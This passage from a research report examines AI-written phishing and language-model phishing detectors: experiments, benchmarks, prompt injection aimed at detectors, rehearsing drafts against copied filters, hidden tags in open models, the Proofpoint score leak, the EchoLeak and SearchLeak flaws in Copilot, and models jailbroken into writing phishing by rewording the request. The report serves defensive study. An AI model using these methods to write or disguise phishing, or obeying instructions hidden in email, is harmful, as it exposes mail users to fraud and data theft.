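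The cost of the message hardly matters in invoice fraud. At three cents per email, rather than the one cent assumed in the earlier example, an attacker who diverts $10,000 breaks even if one email in about 330,000 succeeds.

The safety training of commercial models does little to hinder attackers. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a phishing email but would write the same thing when asked for just an email. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes Meta AI writing one even though the request stated its malicious purpose. The researchers tested such emails on 108 older volunteers in California, and some clicked.

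### Messages from inside the organization

An attacker with a stolen account can use a colleague's authority, whereas a stranger must first persuade the recipient to pay attention. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulated such an attack at an American university. Over about 90 days, they sent 9,129 employees emails that appeared to come from inside the organization. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote half of the versions from the same instructions.

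The emails used three pretexts. In one, the recipient's supervisor asked for information about professional development. In another, an official university address offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse. In the third, an unknown employee offered a job. The table shows how many recipients clicked and how many then entered data on the linked page.

| Pretext | Clicked, human author | Clicked, GPT-4 | Entered data, human author | Entered data, GPT-4 |
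|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The pretext affected clicks far more than the author did. A request from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as a job offer from an unknown colleague, whoever had written it. GPT-4's email got significantly more clicks than the professional's only for the eclipse glasses pretext. Each author wrote one email per pretext, so that result may reflect one good email rather than a general advantage. The researchers had also edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization, which would have made the two authors' emails more alike.

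The supervisor's email was generic and contained nothing private, and a public directory showed who reported to whom. The email still matched private events for some recipients. In a questionnaire that 34 people answered after entering data, some reported that they had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day. An attacker who sends a common request to enough people will sometimes match a real conversation by luck.

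The same respondents gave the internal address as their main reason for trusting the email, with an average agreement of 4.77 out of 5. A real attacker would usually have to steal an account to use that address. Bethany and colleagues skipped this step by having the emails bypass the university's filters.

A filter with access to the recipient's mail would have had more to check here than in Braunschweig. It could have checked whether this supervisor usually asks for information through links and whether the linked site had appeared in earlier emails. The experiment does not show how often these checks would have exposed the forgery.

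### Public posts and private details

Directories and staff pages mostly describe people's work, but social media can also show their hobbies, friends and recent trips. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected up to 20 posts from each of 200 public Instagram profiles and had five language models write phishing emails based on the posts. Most of the useful information appeared in the first few posts, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 were enough.

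The emails used surprisingly little information about each person. A profile contained about eight or nine distinct names of people, places, organizations and similar things, while an email contained between 17 and 50. Only one or two details, such as an interest in music or a recent trip, came from the person's own posts. The models had made up most of the rest.

The invented details looked convincing to outsiders. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't send the emails to their targets. Instead, they asked 70 other people to rate emails for suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The models' emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. The people who rated the models' emails gave genuine emails from the Enron archive an average of 3.11, so they found the models' emails slightly less suspicious than genuine ones.

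The targets could have checked details that the raters couldn't. Someone who receives an email about last month's workshop knows whether they attended one, and a filter that can search their mail could sometimes check this too. Inventing details is therefore risky for an attacker who claims an existing relationship. It is much safer for an attacker who writes as a stranger and invents details only about themselves or their own organization, because the recipient's mail contains nothing that contradicts those details.

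*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the value of private facts. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs, and GPT-4o used these to write eight phishing emails for each person. The emails drew on four levels of detail, each adding to the one before. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

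| Details available to the model | Convincingness, 0 to 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Job responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| A coworker and a shared project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Adding names, titles and responsibilities, which are often public, made no clear difference to the share of participants who would open the link. The share clearly rose when the coworker and the project were added, which an outsider would usually have more trouble finding. Most emails at the last level mentioned the coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47% of those. The rate for the other 58 works out to about 21%. However, GPT-4o decided which emails mentioned the coworker, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

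Details could also backfire. When participants explained their ratings, a third of their comments about personal relevance were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job didn't involve any.

These answers are weak evidence of real behavior, since people who know they are looking at phishing may be more careful than usual, or less careful because the link does nothing. The comparison between levels is more useful than the rates, and suggests that an attacker gains relatively little from adding public facts about someone's job and more from learning who they work with and what they work on.

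### Between the click and the loss

A click rate counts both people who would have lost nothing and people who would have given away a password. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, half of those who clicked on the supervisor's link entered data, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Comparing pretexts by clicks alone therefore understates how much more dangerous the supervisor's email was. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

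A provider can use one person's report of a phishing email to protect everyone else. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, among participants who would not open the link, reporting fell from 37% of choices when the email was least personal to 28% when it was most personal, while deletion rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, personalized phishing leaves the provider with fewer reports to learn from. Each report would also be less useful, because every recipient gets a different email.

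The experiments also stopped at the first email, so they didn't measure how many more people a model could deceive by answering their doubts or starting with a harmless exchange.

Most importantly, click rates measure how well people defend themselves without help. None of the recipients had a language model that checked incoming mail against their own correspondence. Heiding and colleagues had models judge phishing emails, but separately from the field experiment and without the recipients' past mail. We therefore cannot tell from these click rates how many attacks a personal filter would have stopped, or how much genuine mail it would have blocked.

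To measure that, researchers would have to give a personal filter to some recipients chosen at random, leave the others with the ordinary one and send both groups the same attacks. The result would depend on whom the attacker imitated. Private mail helps the filter least when the attacker poses as a conference organizer whom the recipient has never met. It should help most when the attacker poses as a regular supplier with a new bank account, but none of these experiments included such an email.

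## Benchmarks: language models as phishing detectors under attack

Benchmarks test how well language models detect phishing, using emails already labeled as phishing or legitimate. Some also measure how much worse a model does after an attacker has rewritten the emails or added text meant to mislead it.

### How a language model judges an email

A language model can detect phishing when given only a prompt, without further training. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (Lee, 2025) prompted four openly available models to act as a cybersecurity expert and gave them each email's subject, sender, text and links. Each model had to return a verdict, a risk level, a list of the manipulation techniques in the email, recommended actions and a short reason.

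A language model can recognize a request in any wording and judge whether it is plausible. For example, a tax office does not ask for gift cards. The model can also compare the sender's claimed identity with other evidence in the email, such as a link to someone else's site below a well-known company's name.

Judgments like these may carry over to new attacks better than vocabulary does. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that asks several language models about the persuasion techniques in an email and classifies the email by their answers. Nahmias and colleagues trained it only on older phishing and legitimate mail, but it caught 96% of 333 spear-phishing emails written by language models.

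### High scores on public collections

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on a public collection. Heiding and colleagues tested two, mostly on phishing that language models had written. The table shows the best result from each study.

| Study and model | Emails | Share that were phishing | Main result |
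|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Llama 3.1 70B | 6,867 | 71% | 97.2% accuracy |
| Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2,000 | 50% | 95% accuracy |
| Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 381 | 95% | 97.25% of phishing caught |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would work on a real inbox. A program that flagged every email would have been 71% accurate on Lee's collection and 95% accurate on the one that Heiding and colleagues used. Lee's best model wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate mail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged none, but the test had only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false positive rate could be as high as 15%.

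Hasan and colleagues also tried a smaller set of 180 legitimate emails and 20 phishing emails. With a short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 16 of the 20 and raised three false alarms, so 84% of its flags were correct. At the same detection and false alarm rates, if one email in 1,000 were phishing, only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

The prompt partly determines how readily a model flags an email, as a threshold would. When Hasan and colleagues added a list of five warning signs, including an urgent tone and poor grammar, the share of flags that were correct fell from 76% to 58% for GPT-4o, from 84% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 71% to 34% for Grok-3. Genuine mail is often urgent or badly written too. Heiding and colleagues found that models caught more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its sender intended, but the direct question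 made one model, Mistral, raise many false alarms.

Public collections also make the task easier than it is in practice. Their phishing usually comes from one set of sources and their legitimate mail from another, often office mail from 2001 at the energy company Enron, so a trained classifier can do well by learning to tell the sources apart. A language model's training data may even include the test emails. Lee kept only emails of 500 to 2,000 characters, which excludes the one-line question a fraudster might start with.

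Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, show that such scores can fall on newer mail. They trained conventional classifiers, not large language models, on Enron mail and on phishing from 2005 to 2014. Their best classifier scored 99.5% on other mail from the same years, measured by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Its F1 score fell to 84.4% on phishing from 2015 to 2024 and slightly later Enron mail.

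Most of that drop came from false alarms. Recall fell from 99.4% to 93.1%, but the published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 0.09% to 5.5%, or from one legitimate email in 1,100 to one in 18. The later legitimate mail came from the same company as the classifier's training mail and from the period immediately after it. A firm that never adjusted its initial threshold could have the same problem within a year or two.

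### The same model, two very different results

Hasan and colleagues found GPT-4o 95% accurate, but it caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails in a test by Heiding and colleagues. In that test, each model gave every email a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and emails scoring above 50 counted as flagged.

| Kind of phishing | Emails | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
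| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |
| Written by models for real people | 51 | 15% | 100% |
| Written by models for invented people | 250 | 18% | 100% |

GPT-4o had particular trouble detecting phishing written by language models, which made up most of the test. Its average score for those emails addressed to real people was 32, not far above its average of 22 for legitimate mail. Lowering the threshold to catch more phishing would therefore also have caused more false alarms.

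More than half of the volunteers clicked on personalized emails that language models had written for them, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected all 51 emails of this kind without access to the recipients' past mail. A capable model may therefore not need private knowledge of the user to detect phishing in a first email from a stranger.

However, Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and Heiding and colleagues had sent their emails from a domain they had set up for the purpose. An email from a hijacked account would not contain that clue. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how many real conference invitations Claude would have flagged.

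### Ten detectors and many ways of writing phishing

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors on phishing written by language models, the broadest such comparison. Five came from research papers. The other five, which they call industrial, are publicly available tools such as SpamAssassin, not the commercial filters of large mail providers. Most of the ten are rule-based filters or small trained models.

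They scored each detector by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of mistake into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of legitimate emails passed, and FP the number wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

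Two columns of the table below show results for phishing that a program rewrote, either by swapping in synonyms or by having a language model rephrase it freely. The other four show results for phishing that different models generated through the same automated process. The first five detectors are the academic ones.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
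| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.07 | −0.11 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| PiMRef | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
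| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| SpamScanner | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Both rewriting methods started from the same 1,600 phishing messages, so the difference between those columns is due to the rewriting. Free rewriting lowered ScamLLM's performance to the level of guessing and SecureNet's score by more than a third, but SpamAssassin did better on freely rewritten messages than on those with synonyms swapped in.

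The choice of model mattered as much. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC on that mail was no better than SecureNet's, so it must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

Over the whole benchmark, nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written mail, both phishing and legitimate, than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on model-written mail. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sets of mail differ in other ways, so authorship may not explain the whole drop. Eskandarian and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained detectors, which did worse when trained on human-written phishing and tested on model-written phishing, or the reverse.

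The detectors seem to rely on cues that a language model can easily leave out. Chen and colleagues compared phishing emails that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with those that PhishingV3 missed. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed emails, depending on which model wrote them. Requests to log in or submit information were also less common, but a conversational style made no clear difference.

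Persuasive language was also a weaker sign of phishing in mail written by models. In human writing, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination of persuasion techniques that Chen and colleagues reported. Models used more persuasion than people did in phishing, but for most combinations the increase was even larger in legitimate mail. As more suppliers use models to draft invoices and reminders, filters that look for a persuasive tone will become less able to distinguish phishing from legitimate mail.

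The benchmark tests detectors on text, without much of the evidence available to a working mail system. This probably puts PiMRef and SpamAssassin at a disadvantage, since they rely partly on evidence about senders and links. The low scores therefore don't confirm the commercial filter's reported failure at Braunschweig.

### Rewriting, translation and the cost of suspicion

Hasan and colleagues tested rewriting on the larger commercial models. They selected phishing emails that the models had caught, then had GPT-4o rephrase them in professional business language without changing their requests. After they discarded refusals and corrupted text, 189 emails remained. In a separate test, they translated legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

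| Model | Rewritten phishing missed | Legitimate English mail flagged | Legitimate translated mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Grok-3 flagged almost a quarter of ordinary English mail, which makes its apparent immunity to rewriting less impressive. The model that missed the most rewritten phishing also raised the fewest false alarms. This is the usual trade-off between recall and false positives, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

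Translation mainly caused false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged ten times as much legitimate mail after translation as before. The test had only nine phishing emails in each language, too few to show whether translation also helps phishing get through. But the false alarms would force a firm with suppliers in China to lower the detector's sensitivity, which would help attackers who write in Chinese. The firm could partly avoid this by using its own past mail to set a separate threshold for each language.

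Kulal and colleagues tested a cruder disguise, misspellings such as "acc0unt", on their conventional classifiers. One attack program cut the best classifier's accuracy on a sample of phishing emails from 87% to 5%, using about 73 queries per email. After the researchers corrected the spelling, the classifier caught 89% of the emails that had got past it. However, the attack program had not tested its emails against the spelling correction, and an attacker who did so might get more of them through. An attacker with a language model also has little reason to misspell anything.

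### Text addressed to the detector

An attacker can also leave the phishing message as it is and try prompt injection, adding instructions for how the detector should classify the email. Lee found phishing emails that used a font of size zero to hide random words from the recipient, a version of the good-word attack. An attacker could hide instructions to a language model the same way.

Hasan and colleagues added six kinds of misleading text to each of the 189 rewritten emails. The table compares the share of phishing each model missed with and without the added text.

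| Model | Missed without added text | Missed with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% |

The injection backfired with two of the three models, most likely because genuine emails don't tell their readers how to classify them, so the added text was itself a sign of fraud. In another test, Hasan and colleagues added one kind of instruction to 1,000 phishing emails that they had not rewritten. Grok-3 missed 12.3% of these, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. The models might have missed some of these emails even without the injection, because the researchers had not limited this set to emails the models had caught before.

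The researchers measured these low rates on a handful of texts fixed in advance, but attackers who can see what fails will try something else. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues described in 2025, 839 participants made 208,095 different attempts to slip instructions past the defences of a simulated email assistant and make it act without its user's permission. These attempts varied far more than any six templates could, though they targeted an assistant rather than a phishing detector.

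In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A phishing detector that has passed only fixed tests may be just as vulnerable.

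### Rehearsing on a copy

Attackers usually need feedback to adapt, and each test message risks a blocked account. A language model lets them get much of that feedback without contacting the target. Before sending anything, the attacker gives a similar model a detector's prompt, has it judge a draft, and revises the draft until the verdict is favourable. In the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, each offline test adds a small cost but never counts as a flagged query.

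*Spam Filtering's Last Stand* predicted that spammers would rehearse in this way against their own word-counting filters, but a language model can also explain its verdict. Lee's detector lists the manipulation techniques it has found and gives a reason. This helps a suspicious recipient, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can use the same output to decide what to change.

A low miss rate offers little protection if attackers can test their emails on the detector before sending them. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails, and an attacker with access to the same model and prompt could send only those. If the same rate held for repeated rewrites of one email, the attacker would need about eight drafts on average to get one past the detector. Against GPT-4o, the attacker would need about 24, which would cost less than a dollar at the Braunschweig experiment's three cents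 per email.

Rehearsal works less well if the real detector differs from the copy. The ten detectors disagreed, which suggests that a draft that passes one may well fail another. An attacker can rehearse against several models and keep only the drafts that pass them all, but can't copy the reports the provider receives from other users or its record of suspicious links. Chen and colleagues reviewed methods that repeatedly rewrite phishing, score the results and keep the strongest versions. They found few comparisons with phishing written in a single pass, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds help.

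The attacker's copy of the model can't include the bookkeeper's past mail unless the attacker steals that mail. By testing drafts on the copy, the attacker can write a fake note from the timber supplier whose wording the model accepts, but even a thousand tests won't improve the attacker's chance of guessing the right clerk's name.

If the attacker poses as a new customer, their copy of the detector lacks nothing important, so a draft that passes the copy will probably pass the real detector.

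The tests so far have studied private context and phishing by language models separately. Al Barwani et al. gave their detector old emails for context, but tested it on phishing that nobody had adapted to that detector. Chen et al., Hasan et al. and Heiding et al. tested detectors on phishing written or rewritten by language models, but those detectors did not have the recipient's mail. To measure the value of a private store of mail directly, researchers would have to give attackers the model and the prompt, let them rehearse, and then compare a detector that has the recipient's mail with one that has a stranger's.

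### Tags planted in generated phishing

A defender can also plant a secret in the attacker's language model. *Paladin*, by Pang, Meng and colleagues, proposes that companies train their open models before release to add a hidden tag whenever they write phishing. A mail filter given the tag can then look for it without any information about the recipient.

The simplest tag is a pattern of characters with no width, which readers can't see but a short program can find. An attacker can remove it just as easily by cleaning up the text. A subtler tag lies in the choice of words. At points in a sentence where several words would fit, training makes the model slightly prefer some of them. To find this tag, the filter calculates how probable the email's text is under the tagged model and under the original one:

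tag score = log P(text | tagged model) − log P(text | original model)

A marked difference from the usual score suggests that the tagged model wrote the email as phishing. Pang and colleagues tested this method on versions of Llama and Qwen. They reported that it detected tagged phishing with over 90% accuracy, or about 85% with the subtler tags, and took roughly 1% as long as comparable methods. They also limited how much the training could change the model's normal output, so that people selling the model to criminals would be less likely to notice the change.

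The model adds the tag only if it treats the request as a phishing request. Pang and colleagues point out that a user can avoid the word "phishing" and ask for an email that encourages people to click a link. The bookkeeper's attacker asks only for a polite note about new bank details, which honest suppliers also need to write. If the model tagged every such note, the filter would flag the honest ones too.

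The secret is also hard to keep. Every mail provider that uses the tags must know how to find them, and one leak would expose them all. Pang and colleagues concede that anyone who learns of the tags can remove them by training the model further. Even if the tags stay secret, they mark only text written by a tagged model. Attackers can keep using open models released without tags, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

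## Incidents and reports from deployed mail systems

In 2019, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security copied a classifier in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, and used the copy to write emails that the real filter scored more favorably. PromptRiskDB, a catalog of AI security cases, lists the attack as an exercise in its entry *ProofPoint Evasion*. According to AVID, a similar catalog, the work appeared in a talk at the DerbyCon security conference that year.

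### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint's filter wrote scores into the headers of the emails it checked. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, anyone who collected these scores could train a copycat classifier and learn from it how to write emails that scored better.

The headers containing a filter's scores normally go only to the recipient, but an outsider could sometimes see them. If a company's filter accepted an email to a nonexistent address, a later mail server could reject it and return it to the sender with the scores still in the header.

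An attacker learns much more from a score than from a verdict. If adding the colleague's surname from the earlier example lowers the score from 4.2 to −0.4, the attacker learns the surname's weight at once. Lowd and Meek's attackers saw only verdicts and needed thousands of queries to learn less. Proofpoint's classifier may not have been a simple sum of weights, but an attacker can train a copy on its scores in much the same way.

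Customers could close the leak without changing the classifier. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends having the filter check that each recipient exists, which prevents the bounces. Customers could also turn off the scores added to headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10. It explained that the leaked score was an intermediate figure that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy of the scoring would soon be out of date. Most customers also ran a second, newer engine. Proofpoint wrote that this engine updates its scoring "uniquely per recipient" and that the researchers' method therefore doesn't work on it.

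This is close to Graham's argument for personal filters, but it comes from a company defending its product. Proofpoint published no test of the newer engine alongside the claim and didn't explain what differs between recipients. The engine might have data on whom each recipient does business with, or only on which newsletters they like.

However, the way the scores leaked gives the claim some support. An address that doesn't exist has no past mail, so a score in a bounce message from it can reveal only the part of the filter that all users share. An attacker could use such bounces to learn how the filter treats the word "invoice", but not who usually sends invoices to the bookkeeper.

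### Replies inside real conversations

An attacker can get the bookkeeper's private context by stealing either the bookkeeper's mailbox or a correspondent's. In an attack known as conversation hijacking, a criminal who gets into the timber supplier's account can wait for the clerk to send a genuine invoice, then reply in the same thread that the supplier has changed banks. The reply includes the real correspondence, and the account number may be the only detail the bookkeeper's filter can check against past mail that is wrong.

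The supplier's mail provider may have better evidence in its records of how the clerk uses the account, but the bookkeeper's filter doesn't have access to those records if the two firms use different providers. The attacker can also copy the thread and continue it from a similar address. This gives the bookkeeper's filter more evidence, because an address with no history is continuing an old conversation.

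The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes two frauds that show how a real transaction can make a false request believable. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received a compromised email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The email seemed to come from the title company, which handles the transfer of ownership. In August, a group of home buyers wired over $449,000 after receiving an email from someone posing as their attorneys.

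A record of past payments probably wouldn't have exposed either request. Most people pay a title company once, so their mail contains no usual account number to compare with the new one. The bookkeeper's filter can make this comparison only because the firm pays the same supplier repeatedly.

Banks stopped a related fraud because the criminals reused an account that another victim had reported. After the Missouri complaint, the FBI asked banks to freeze the account, which had also received money from other people. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, regardless of what the criminals had told the city, and the city's bank was able to recall the money.

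### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, compared with about $1,100 for complaints classified as phishing or spoofing. In the earlier calculation for invoice fraud, we assumed that a success brings in $10,000. At $123,000 per success and three cents per email, an attacker would break even with one success in about four million emails.

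The average probably overstates what criminals keep. Victims have more reason to report large losses than small ones, and banks recover some of the money. In 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds, the FBI's recovery team asked banks to act, and the banks froze 58% of the money that criminals had tried to steal.

The FBI's categories do not show how often criminals hijack email accounts. Its "business email compromise" category includes both hijacked accounts and simple impersonation. The bureau separately reports about 4,700 complaints of "account takeover", with losses of $359.7 million, but these seem to concern bank accounts. The study of lateral phishing by Ho and colleagues measures email account hijacking more directly but is several years old.

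For 2025, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mentioned AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10.3 million (4.8%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |

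AI almost certainly played a part in more than the one in 183 cases of business email compromise that these figures show, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote an email. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is easier to recognize afterwards as AI-generated, which may be one reason investment victims mentioned AI more often. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

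The trends over time are also hard to interpret.

| Year | Business email compromise complaints | Losses | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Of these, from people aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | 298,878 | 2,856 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | 193,407 | 23,252 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 191,561 | 48,064 |

Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise rose 16% in 2025, which would fit the idea that language models are making this fraud easier. But phishing complaints fell 36% between 2023 and 2025, while language models were getting better and cheaper. Over the same period, the share of phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 1% to 25%. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years. A change in how people file complaints or how the FBI classifies them seems more likely, and it could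 hide a real rise or fall in phishing.

As CyberScoop noted, the figures include only what people submit to the FBI, and an unknown number of victims never report anything. Underreporting may affect business email compromise less than most crimes, because a supplier who hasn't been paid will eventually ask for the money. A stolen password that causes no visible loss may never lead to a complaint.

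The complaints also can't show how well filters work, because they leave out the emails that filters stopped. Suppose criminals get 25,000 fraudulent emails through in a year. They might have sent 50,000, of which filters blocked half, or 2.5 million, of which filters blocked 99%. The number of complaints could be the same in both cases. Mail providers can count the emails they block but not the attacks they fail to recognize, and they choose which figures to publish.

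### Assistants that read strangers' mail

A language model that answers questions about a user's mail has access to the private context that a personal filter would need, and strangers can add text to its input by sending an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant of this kind, can draw on an organization's emails, files, chats and other internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

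In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Copilot that became known as EchoLeak. With one specially written email, an attacker could get private data from Copilot without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defenses. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, these included a classifier meant to detect prompt injection and a safeguard that removed links from Copilot's output.

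Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traced the flaw to a combination that had already caused similar leaks in a dozen other products. The system had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send information out. An ordinary word-counting filter may do the first two, but it outputs only a score.

If an attacker had used EchoLeak against the building firm, they could have learned the clerk's name, the usual invoice format and the details of the late delivery without stealing a password. The bookkeeper's four years of mail would then have helped the attacker write a convincing forgery.

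Microsoft had fixed the flaw by June 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim wouldn't have clicked on anything or noticed anything missing, and any search for past attacks depends largely on Microsoft's own records.

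A year later, Varonis Threat Labs combined three bugs in Copilot's search function into another data-stealing attack, which it named SearchLeak. This one required the victim to click a link, after which an attacker could take emails, calendar entries and files. The Next Web pointed out that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that check links were unlikely to flag it. The Berkeley detector had missed a link to Dropbox for a similar reason.

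Microsoft fixed SearchLeak too, but the flaw's severity ratings conflict. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), Microsoft rated it critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another 2026 flaw that could expose information. Microsoft had already fixed it completely when it published the notice, and wrote that it was publishing only to be more open about such flaws. Customers had nothing to install, so they might never have heard of the flaw without the notice. Public lists of these flaws therefore depend on what outside researchers find and what companies decide to disclose. A company that discloses more may look less secure than one that fixes its flaws without announcing them.

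### What a personal filter should be able to do

Aim Labs drew a general rule from EchoLeak, quoted by TechRepublic, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data". A personal filter can't follow this rule strictly, because its purpose is to compare a stranger's email with the user's private mail.

The filter can still be much safer than an assistant if its designers limit what it can do. It needs to read the new email and the relevant old ones, but it only has to return a verdict. If it can't open links, send messages or write text that a stranger will see, an attacker who takes control of it through an email has almost no way to get private data out. The attacker could still make it deliver the email, so these limits protect the bookkeeper's private data better than the firm's money.

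An attacker who can see the verdict can still use it to check guesses at the clerk's name, but this is much slower than getting an assistant to send the whole thread.

Explaining a warning increases the risk that the filter's private knowledge will reach an attacker. If the filter tells a bookkeeper that the supplier's invoices usually come from a particular clerk, and the bookkeeper quotes that warning in a reply asking whether the email is genuine, the attacker learns the clerk's name. Proofpoint's filter similarly put its scores in email headers because administrators found them useful, and bounce messages carried those scores to outsiders.

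### Warnings of automated attacks

In late 2026, government agencies repeatedly warned about attackers using AI, mostly for break-ins rather than phishing. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, originally built for authorized security testing, in which an AI model looks for weaknesses in a computer system and exploits them. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

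*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacks the NCSC described targeted internet-connected services. Such attacks can work without deceiving anyone, so a rise in them is not evidence that language models are beating mail filters.

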